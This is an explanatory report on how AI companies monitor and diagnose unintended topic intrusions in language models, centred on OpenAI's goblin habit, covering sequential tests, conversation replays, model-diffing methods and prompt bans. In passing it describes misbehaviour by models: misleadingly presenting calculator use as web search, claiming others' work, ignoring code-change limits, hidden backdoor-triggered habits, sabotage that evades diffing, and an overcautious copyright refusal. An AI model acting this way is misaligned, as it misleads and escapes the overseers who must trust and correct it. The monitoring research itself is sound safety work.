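The scores are set so that, if nothing has changed, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. It follows that

$$P\left(W_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1,000, and the chance that this ever happens without a real change is at most one in 1,000.

A simple version for goblins is a bet that the rate has risen from a known 0.02% to 0.055%. Each response with a goblin multiplies the wealth by 2.75, and each response without one multiplies it by about 0.99965. If the rate has risen to 0.055%, the wealth reaches 1,000 after roughly 35,000 responses on average. The earlier comparison needed 95,000, partly because it had to estimate the old rate from a sample of the old version's responses.

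Richter and colleagues tested their rule on toxic language. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and checked whether the rule could distinguish the altered versions from the originals. Using up to 2,000 samples, it detected almost 80% of the changes even in the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. The false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5% for all three models. The rule's tolerance is adjustable, so a company can ignore changes too small to matter.

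A gambler who bets on a change loses money while nothing happens. In the goblin example, the wealth typically falls to about 0.0006 after 50,000 uneventful responses, and a fault that begins then takes about twice as long to detect. A common remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but then the guarantee no longer holds and a false alarm will eventually occur. The company has to choose between rarer false alarms and faster detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of language models in general as the same trade-off.

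### Why the results need splitting

An average over all traffic can hide a serious fault that affects only a small part of it. Suppose a chatbot mentions South Africa in 1% of its answers, and a faulty prompt raises this to 11% in one product that handles 0.5% of the traffic. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%. With the same false-alarm rate and power as before, detecting that rise would take about 1.25 million responses from before the change and as many from after it. Within the affected product, about 170 responses from each period would be enough, and the company would collect 170 for every 34,000 or so responses across all its traffic.

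The best way to split topic counts to reveal a fault depends on where the fault entered. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated under one personality setting. The prompt altered in May 2025 was for Grok's bot on X, so splitting the counts by product could have isolated the fault. A fault in the training data for one language might appear mainly in that language.

Anthropic has twice described how mixed results delayed a diagnosis. In August 2025, a routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. Once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none. In spring 2026, three changes reduced the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each affected a different part of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's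 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

Intrusions caused by saved memories need to be measured separately for each user, but one person rarely generates enough answers to estimate a rate. The company can instead count users who get the same out-of-place subject several times in, say, their last ten answers. Reading answers together also reveals habits that look harmless in a single answer. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an AI judge picked out a ChatGPT conversation in which the model had ended eight consecutive replies with the same question about whether to continue, and the user eventually asked it to stop.

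Splitting the data into more groups adds comparisons, which require a stricter threshold. This increases the required sample only moderately, as the example with 50,000 words shows. The bigger problem is that some groups, such as speakers of a less common language, may not generate enough responses for any useful comparison.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

All of this monitoring starts after users have the new version. To test a model earlier, OpenAI now replays past conversations:

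1. Software samples recent ChatGPT conversations and removes the final answer from each.
2. The new model writes its own answer in place of the old one.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other graders count the known kinds.
4. After the release, the company repeats the counts on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate of prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

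For GPT-5.4, a simpler forecast that kept every rate at its GPT-5.2 level worked about as well overall as the replays. The replays did better mainly on behaviours that changed substantially, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

The clearest success was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI did not catch the behaviour before release, but researchers later ran the audit on replayed conversations and found that the audit would have caught it. The largest failure involved the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. Researchers used replays to predict a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product.

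Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding sessions with both the new model and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored restrictions on what code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor.

None of the 20 categories in the main study covers stray subjects. Employees noticed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins while trying it out in Codex. But OpenAI notes that replays can measure any property of a model's answers, and they would work well for counting mentions of goblins. Both models can answer exactly the same requests, so a news event or a rise in fiction writing would not distort the comparison. OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations for each of several models, slightly more than the earlier calculation requires for tracking 50,000 words. It estimates that replays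 cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and the goblin rates in that calculation are at least 40 times higher than that limit.

Such a count would be more reliable if the old model also wrote new answers in the replay software, so that differences between the software and the live product affect both models. The company should also separately check conversations that already mention a goblin, because an earlier mention makes another more likely with either model.

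Replaying requests could also test a change to a system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling it to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed it after four days. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's system prompt and gradually releases changes that might make the model less capable.

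### Privacy limits

Monitoring live traffic means processing private conversations, and the rules that protect users leave some of those conversations unmonitored. For its main study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The study also left out business accounts, developers' use of the API, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it would have missed a habit that appeared only in the excluded data.

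Removing personal details can distort a measurement. OpenAI suspects that this step made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate more facts than it did. Software that deletes names could also delete evidence of topic intrusion, since the subject that Claude Mythos Preview kept raising was a person, Mark Fisher.

Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. During the faults of August 2025, this protected users' privacy but kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the problem. Counting a known topic requires less access than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. Software can check each answer for the topic, add any match to a total for that language and product, and keep no text. A total for a very small group could still reveal something about the people in it. Canary prompts avoid this privacy risk because they contain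 no user data.

Researchers outside the companies can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though the conversations were two to three years old. About 3% of the sampled conversations contain only a greeting, which is of little use for studying most kinds of misbehaviour but makes a good canary prompt.

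## Finding an intrusion nobody thought to look for

Someone has to choose which words to count before a count can reveal an intrusion. OpenAI's first check covered "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed it, and the company did not identify the other creatures until months later.

A company can count every word its models use, but a subject may be spread over many words. Claude could tell a user to go to sleep by mentioning bed, rest or an early start, and the count for each might barely rise. New versions also differ in length, tone and formatting, so the list of words that became more common would be long, and someone would still have to find the relevant entry.

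Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find differences in their behaviour or internals. An engineer doesn't need to suspect a particular subject beforehand, because the comparison produces a list of differences that the engineer can check for subjects that don't belong.

### Comparing what two versions write

The simplest methods need only the models' answers. Both versions answer the same requests, a procedure proposes differences, and the engineer tests each proposal on fresh answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of generating the proposals:

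- In the language-model method, a model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and a model summarises each group in a sentence.
- In the sparse-autoencoder method, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers. A sparse autoencoder, the type of network that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, breaks the reader's activations into features. Software then picks out the features that are active more often on one version's answers.

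They used 1,000 real user requests to generate proposals and 500 others to test them. A judge model decided whether each proposed difference appeared in a pair of answers and, if so, whether it pointed to the right version.

The two methods were about equally accurate but detected different things. In one test, both found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That difference always pointed to the right version, but it appeared in only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

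The sparse-autoencoder method gave more specific descriptions than the language-model method. Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, in which 13.9% of answers contained a table, up from 0.7%. With the language-model method, they found that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". With the sparse-autoencoder method, they found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw the tables.

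The general description is more useful for tables, but it could hide a problem like the goblins. A model summarising a group of goblin metaphors might accurately call them "playful imagery", which wouldn't lead anyone to the goblins. A feature that responds to goblins would identify them, if the autoencoder had learned one. This is an inference from the tables, since none of the three comparisons involved an intruding subject.

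Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never surfaced in the responses, so neither method could find it. Rare habits cause a similar problem. If a word appears in 0.055% of responses, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 58% chance of not containing it.

### A search for side effects

A procedure that proposes many differences will also propose false ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline with a strict test for each proposal:

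1. Software sorts prompts into groups on similar subjects and collects answers from the original and the altered model.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. A second language model receives the hypothesis and a fresh answer, without knowing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
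4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models' answers.

To limit how many false hypotheses passed by luck, Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ hypotheses by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the models did not differ, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value. The first $k$ hypotheses pass, and on average at most a fraction $q$ of them should be false. The researchers set $q$ to 0.05. With 50 hypotheses, the threshold is 0.001 if only one passes and 0.037 if 37 do. This is more lenient than dividing the risk equally among all comparisons, which would hold every hypothesis to 0.001.

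They audited three changes to open Llama models, with 200 hypotheses for each. The counts are averages over three runs:

| Change | Hypotheses that passed | Unexpected effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 146 | The model rejected harm and deception more consistently |
| Ten edits to individual facts | 91 | The model drifted to unrelated political subjects and was more willing to justify harm |
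| Training to forget Harry Potter | 11 | The model more often left factual sentences unfinished or completed them wrongly |

The edited model developed behavior very close to topic intrusion. It often ignored the prompt and turned to politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the USSR. When given one group of prompts about entertainers, it routinely described them as political figures. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the subject probably came from the edits. A standard personality test that scores only yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

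Pope and colleagues made the edits with ROME. After a single edit, its failures depended on the edited name being in the text. After ten edits in a row, the subject appeared even without that cue. The study did not test how many edits it takes to cause this.

The pipeline can also detect a changed prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. The hypotheses identified the persona in every run, even though they were generated from prompts about other traits.

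A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. The results also depend heavily on the prompts. For the model that had forgotten Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality questions passed, but 10 of the 50 from prompts about people and other named subjects did. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about $0.09, or $18 for all 200, so a company could afford to try several sets of prompts.

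### Reading the difference inside the model

Training can make a model bring up a subject more often, but still too rarely for it to appear in a sample of answers. Comparing the model's internals before and after training can sometimes reveal the subject anyway.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model from before fine-tuning and one from after it on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

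$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging largely cancels changes specific to individual texts and keeps whatever fine-tuning added to the activations on all texts.

The researchers interpreted the resulting vector in two main ways. They decoded it into a ranked list of tokens, for instance by treating it as the output of the model's final layer. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

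The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning. It could send a limited number of prompts to each fine-tuned model and its original, and another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

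| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the activation results but could not ask any questions did better than one that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results.

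Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them. The models had evidently learned to keep the subject active even where it was unhelpful.

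Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 pieces of web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. One small Llama model lost its traces at the lowest level of mixing, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned, so a faint trace does not necessarily mean that the model failed to learn.

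### Later tests and rival methods

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three of the models that gave bad advice, and its scores support the main result. The agent averaged 3.55 when it had the activation results and 1.80 when it could only question the models. With a newer tool, a network that describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences, the average was 2.67. The tool's descriptions often began with remarks about genre and format, which the agent tended to mistake for the main finding. The descriptions also included "book" for almost every model, whether or not that was the hidden word, so a subject that recurs in them may come from the tool itself.

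Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid activations and compare the models' logits, which are the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit. At each of 30 positions in 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, the software lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they made the list. A token can rank highly even if its probability is still too low for it to appear in many answers.

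Kocher and colleagues compared this method with the activation method on training data containing up to twice as much unrelated text as text on the trained subject. The logits revealed more relevant tokens and led to better grades at every ratio.

They also tested a model with 52 planted habits that other researchers had trained it to conceal. The top tokens related to at least a third of these habits. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, and "chocolate" was the eighth-ranked token. The choice of text still mattered, since a habit of using colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

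The most direct method for examining trained habits is to subtract one model's weights from the other's, find the main directions in which the changed weights push the activations, and decode those directions into tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared this method with the other two on a small Qwen model trained to bring up whales whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none without it, so someone who read only its answers to ordinary prompts would not have found the habit.

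Each method ranked about 72,500 words, and the table gives the rank of the first word related to whales. The improved decoder better accounts for how later layers transform a direction.

| What the method compares | Standard decoder | Improved decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | Not applicable |
| Activations | 131 | 2 |
| Weights | 28 | 1 |

Whales are at the top of both the logit and weight lists, but further down the basic activation list than most people would read. The scores measure how visible the answer is to someone who already knows it, not whether an engineer would recognise "whale" as the problem in a list that also contained "the", "for" and "who".

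Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts but with ordinary answers, and none of the methods ranked whales highly for it. But in one version of a test on a model trained to stop refusing when a trigger appeared, refusal words ranked just as highly for the control. Their high ranking therefore showed only that the training data contained refusals. The word "goblin" could likewise rank highly if a company added fantasy novels to its training data, so a high ranking would be a reason to check the model's answers, but not proof of an intrusion.

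They also found that deliberate changes to a model's training or weights could defeat each type of comparison, and that no single method resisted all such changes. This matters more for sabotage than for accidents like OpenAI's, where nobody was trying to hide the mentions of goblins.

### From laboratory models to real releases

Most of these test models are easier cases than a commercial release, because their developers trained them last and most intensively on what the method had to find. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after the kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

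Broad training does not always hide a narrow change, though. Another test compared the fine-tuned chatbots with the raw models from before any chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the narrow training. The agent did about as well as before. But the narrow training had come last and by itself, whereas the Nerdy reward operated alongside others, which makes OpenAI's case more like the mixed data, where the traces faded. The better results from logits are encouraging, but Kocher and colleagues diluted the subject only to a third of the training data, and goblins presumably made up a far smaller share of OpenAI's.

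How researchers plant a habit also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an investigating agent various tools. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. Tools that read activations raised its success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of models trained on documents describing their behaviours. The same tools made almost no difference on comparable models trained on example conversations. With the best tool overall, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, the agent reached 58.0% without access to the internals.

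These tools examined one model at a time, so the results do not directly test model diffing. But 20 of the 33 models in the study by Minder and colleagues were also trained on documents, which may have made them unusually easy to interpret. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well tools explain model behaviour, it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

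A new release may also have a different architecture, which rules out simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's. The activation vectors may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the same position can mean different things in each model. The logit method has a similar restriction, since both models must split text into the same tokens.

A crosscoder gets around this by learning a single dictionary of features for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models uses. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found an unexpected feature that controls refusals to reproduce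 copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only some of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening, followed by tests of each candidate.

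Crosscoders can also miss a narrow change between closely related models. They are trained to reproduce activations, and a small change that rarely matters adds little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that rewards reproducing the difference between the two models. On ten test models, this worked about as well as the activation subtraction, but it required about 200 million tokens of text, compared with 50,000 per model for the subtraction.

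A developer can compare copies of the same model saved before and after each stage of training, which avoids the problem of different architectures and leaves fewer changes to sort through. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise tests. OpenAI could have compared copies from before and after the reinforcement learning that included the Nerdy reward. None of these studies tried to rediscover an accidental habit like this, so it is not known whether "goblin" would have stood out.

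### What each method needs and can detect

The table lists the costs of the published tests, excluding the work of checking the results. The last column assumes that engineers use each method as its developers did.

| Method | Access needed | Typical cost | Places of entry it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from both versions | 1,000 requests per version, or about $0.09 per hypothesis | Prompt, activations and weights |
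| Comparing logits | Scores for all tokens, and a shared way of dividing text into tokens | 30,000 positions per model | Weights |
| Subtracting activations | Activations from two models with the same architecture | 50,000 tokens per model, plus decoding and steering | Weights, if the training was narrow |
| Crosscoder | Activations from both models | 100 to 200 million tokens | Weights |
| Subtracting weights | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | No text, apart from fitting the improved decoder once per original model | Weights |

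Comparing answers can detect the most kinds of intrusion because every kind eventually appears in an answer. It detects an intrusion caused by a changed system prompt only if the requests go through the live product, and it cannot show where the subject entered. It is the one method in the table that works for outsiders who can only send questions to a chatbot.

A weight comparison cannot detect a changed system prompt. If xAI had compared Grok's weights from before and after the change of May 2025, and only the prompt had changed, it would have found no difference. That result would still have been useful, since identical weights rule out training as the cause. Checking whether two files are identical also takes much less computation than any of the methods in the table.

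Engineers could adapt the comparisons of logits and activations to detect intrusions that enter through a prompt or steering vector, although these studies did not try it. They would run the same model with and without the suspect prompt or vector. For simple steering, the difference between the two runs' activations at the steered layer would be exactly the added vector, which the engineers could then decode.

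Saved memories require a different comparison because the product itself hasn't changed. The company would have to run the same model on the same request with and without one user's memories, then repeat this for other users.

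## Stopping an intrusion and preventing its return

How fast a company can stop an intrusion depends on where the topic enters the system. Engineers can restore an old system prompt or switch off a steering vector within minutes, and a user can delete a saved memory just as quickly. An intrusion that comes from the model's weights continues until the company retrains the model, retires it, or finds a workaround.

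| Place of entry | Repair | What the repair leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restore the previous version | Stray replies in conversations already under way |
| Saved memory | Delete the entry | The original conversation, from which the product may save the fact again |
| Activations | Switch off the steering | Stray replies in conversations already under way |
| Weights | Return to an older model | Any habit that the older model already had |
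| Weights | Train again without the cause | Related habits that nobody identified |
| Weights | Forbid the subject in the system prompt | The habit itself, wherever the instruction is missing |

Stray replies left in a conversation make further ones more likely, so a user may have to start a new conversation after the repair.

Restoring a prompt also requires knowing which version was good. Grok's July 2025 failure began when a code update brought back old instructions. Keeping each project's memories separate prevents some intrusions that deleting memories can fix only after they occur.

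### OpenAI's repairs

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI first retired the Nerdy personality, whose responses had contained two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, the total should have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to this step, but gives no figure. Retiring a personality doesn't change the model's weights, so goblins still appeared in ordinary answers.

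The company then made two changes to its training. It removed the reward that had favoured goblins, and it filtered training data that contained creature words. These do different jobs, as the earlier invented example of the feedback loop shows. There, each model learned from the previous model's answers, and ten rounds of training with the faulty reward multiplied the odds of a goblin by about 6.2. If a filter deletes a share $f$ of the examples with goblins, then from one model to the next

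$$\text{odds}_{\text{next}} \approx m\,(1-f)\,\text{odds}_{\text{now}}$$

where $m$ is 6.2 with the reward and 1 without it. Removing the reward alone stops the growth but leaves the habit at its current level. Filtering alone would have to delete about 84% of the goblin examples just to keep the habit from growing. With the reward gone, even a filter that catches half of them halves the odds with each new model.

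A keyword filter can delete good fantasy stories and miss creatures that aren't on its list. It would also leave other playful metaphors in the data, even if the Nerdy reward favoured them.

Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins in Codex, the company added an instruction to the coding agent's prompt. The instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins", also lists gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and "other animals or creatures", and allows them only when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reproduces the surrounding text, which includes a rule that the tone of the final answer must match the model's personality. The ban appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica article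 quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026).

A TidBITS post published six days after OpenAI's account describes ChatGPT adding goblins to a long conversation about a presentation. It lists eight examples, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." Because OpenAI mentions the instruction banning goblins only for Codex, the anecdote is better evidence that the habit was still in the weights than that the ban had failed. The examples also come from a single conversation, in which each goblin made the next one more likely.

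A version of GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for more than three months after the diagnosis. OpenAI announced on 6 August 2026 that new versions of GPT-5.6 would replace GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the newer models still have the habit, because OpenAI's accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 give no goblin rates comparable to the earlier ones. The best available hint is in OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, which warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a list of expressions to forbid, such as "delve", "leverage" and "Bottom Line:". The list contains no creatures, and OpenAI would probably have included goblins if GPT-6 Astra mentioned them as often as GPT-5.5 did. This is weak evidence, however, because the list doesn't show how often the model mentions them.

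### Whether forbidding a subject works

A prompt that forbids goblins has to mention them. People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of one, and two studies have looked for a similar effect in language models.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues tested nine open models with 5,000 prompts in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025). A typical prompt asked for text about farm animals and forbade any mention of sheep. The researchers added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, then measured the probability of "sheep" as the next word. The filler was related text (such as sentences about cows and pigs), grammatical sentences with little content, or repetition of the prompt's content.

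They report the change in the forbidden word's probability as

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden word} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ is the relative length of the filler. The baseline $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the word after the longest 5% of fillers. A value of 1 means that the word is twice as probable as in the baseline, and the researchers call any positive value a rebound.

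Rebound appeared immediately after the ban. It averaged about 2.7 for related text, 2.2 for grammatical filler and 1.5 for repetition across the nine models and all filler lengths, counting only increases. Related text produced the most rebound in only five of the models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed almost no rebound with any filler.

The choice of baseline makes these results hard to apply to Codex. Both sides of the comparison contain the ban, so a positive value means only that the forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than much later. The same could happen after a sentence that mentioned sheep in passing, since models tend to repeat recent words. Testing whether a ban backfires requires a comparison with no ban. Mann and colleagues describe such a comparison, but their headline results use the other baseline. They also measured probabilities at a single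 point rather than having the models write answers.

Even at face value, the results don't suggest that a ban is especially risky in a long prompt. In nearly every test, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the filler lengths, and a user's request to Codex may come thousands of words after the instruction about goblins.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked inside the models. They took 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote several versions of each request. One version left the concept out, one asked the model to include it and others forbade it. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. For an activation vector $h$ and a concept $c$, the probe's score is

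$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

where training sets $w_c$ and $b_c$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A probe could succeed simply by recognising the forbidden name in the prompt. To reduce this problem, the researchers also forbade concepts by description, for example telling the model not to mention a large white mammal of the Arctic. These are the average scores:

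| Model | Concept absent | Forbidden by description | Requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The forbidden concept was still easy to detect, though less so than when the prompt asked for it, with a few exceptions in early layers. At layer 4 of the Llama model, for instance, a probe limited to the tokens associated with the concept scored 0.883 when the prompt banned the concept by name and 0.873 when the prompt requested it. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that a true white-bear effect would usually make the concept easier to detect when banned than when requested.

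### Why a detectable concept may stay unspoken

A model that obeys a ban on goblins has to represent goblins somehow, or it could not tell which words to avoid. Suppose that $z$ is how strongly the activations represent them. Some parts of the model use this information to make the word "goblin" more likely, and others use it to make the word less likely. In a simple model, the change in the word's log-odds is

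$$(a - b)\,z$$

where $a$ is the strength of the parts that promote the word and $b$ the strength of those that suppress it. A probe detects $z$, but the answer depends on $a - b$ as well. With the invented values $z = 2$, $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the log-odds fall by 8 and the word becomes about 3,000 times less likely. If the model overlooks the ban, so that $b = 0$, they rise by 2 and the odds are about seven times higher than if the prompt had never mentioned goblins.

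Mann and colleagues disabled, one at a time, the attention heads of Llama-3-8B (the units that carry out attention within each layer). They found that about 27% of the heads promoted the forbidden word, 30% suppressed it, and the rest made little difference. Most of the rebound came from just 15 to 20 heads.

The Yale study's published figures on what models wrote can't show how well a ban works, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that broke the ban. The concept's name appeared in 48.3% of answers when the prompt asked for it, in 10.0% when the prompt left it out and in none when the prompt forbade it. But only 375 of the 408 answers remain in the group where the prompt forbade it. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate was 8.1%, hardly better than the 10.0% with no ban.

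In the same study, answers to prompts that banned a concept were slightly closer in meaning to that concept than answers to prompts without the ban, with average similarities of 0.285 and 0.273. But answers to control prompts, which banned something unrelated (flowers instead of white bears, for example), were even closer to the original concept, at 0.297. The increase therefore probably has more to do with prohibitions in general than with the particular concept banned.

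### What the Codex instruction adds

Codex has a model with a real trained habit, a ban in a long working prompt and ordinary users, all of which both experiments lack. OpenAI could see the results in its own traffic and thought the instruction worth including. But it didn't publish how often the model mentioned goblins before and after the ban, so nobody outside the company knows whether the ban stopped nearly all the mentions or only some. Engineers may have repeated the ban because one copy wasn't enough, or the repetition may be an accident of how they assembled the prompt.

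Outsiders could have measured the ban's effect. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with GPT-5.5 after deleting every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins". Someone could give the same tasks to both versions and count the answers that mention goblins. If goblins appeared in 5% of answers without the ban and 1% with it (again, invented rates), about 550 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference, at the false-alarm rate and power used earlier for monitoring.

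Such a test should also count creatures that belong in the answer, because a ban can suppress those too. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that it began nearly every reply with their name. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, another user reported six conversations in which it never used their name. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's Justin Bleuel's explanation that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected".

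Bleuel did not say whether OpenAI had made the request in a prompt or through training. If it was a line in the prompt, the change of model may explain the excess. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors, so a line that only reduced mentions of a topic in an older model could eliminate them in the new one. The Codex instruction reduces this risk by making an exception for relevant creatures, but "absolutely and unambiguously" is a strict standard that could exclude reasonable suggestions, such as an otter when a developer asks for a fun project name.

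### Treating the symptom

Some critics considered OpenAI's repair superficial. A reward had taught the model a habit its designers never intended, and nobody noticed until the results reached users. Banning the word "goblin" does not fix that process, which could just as easily teach a habit that is more harmful and harder to see. The ban also removes evidence of the fault, since OpenAI found the faulty reward because goblins appeared in ordinary answers. If it had suppressed them at the first complaint, it might never have found the cause.

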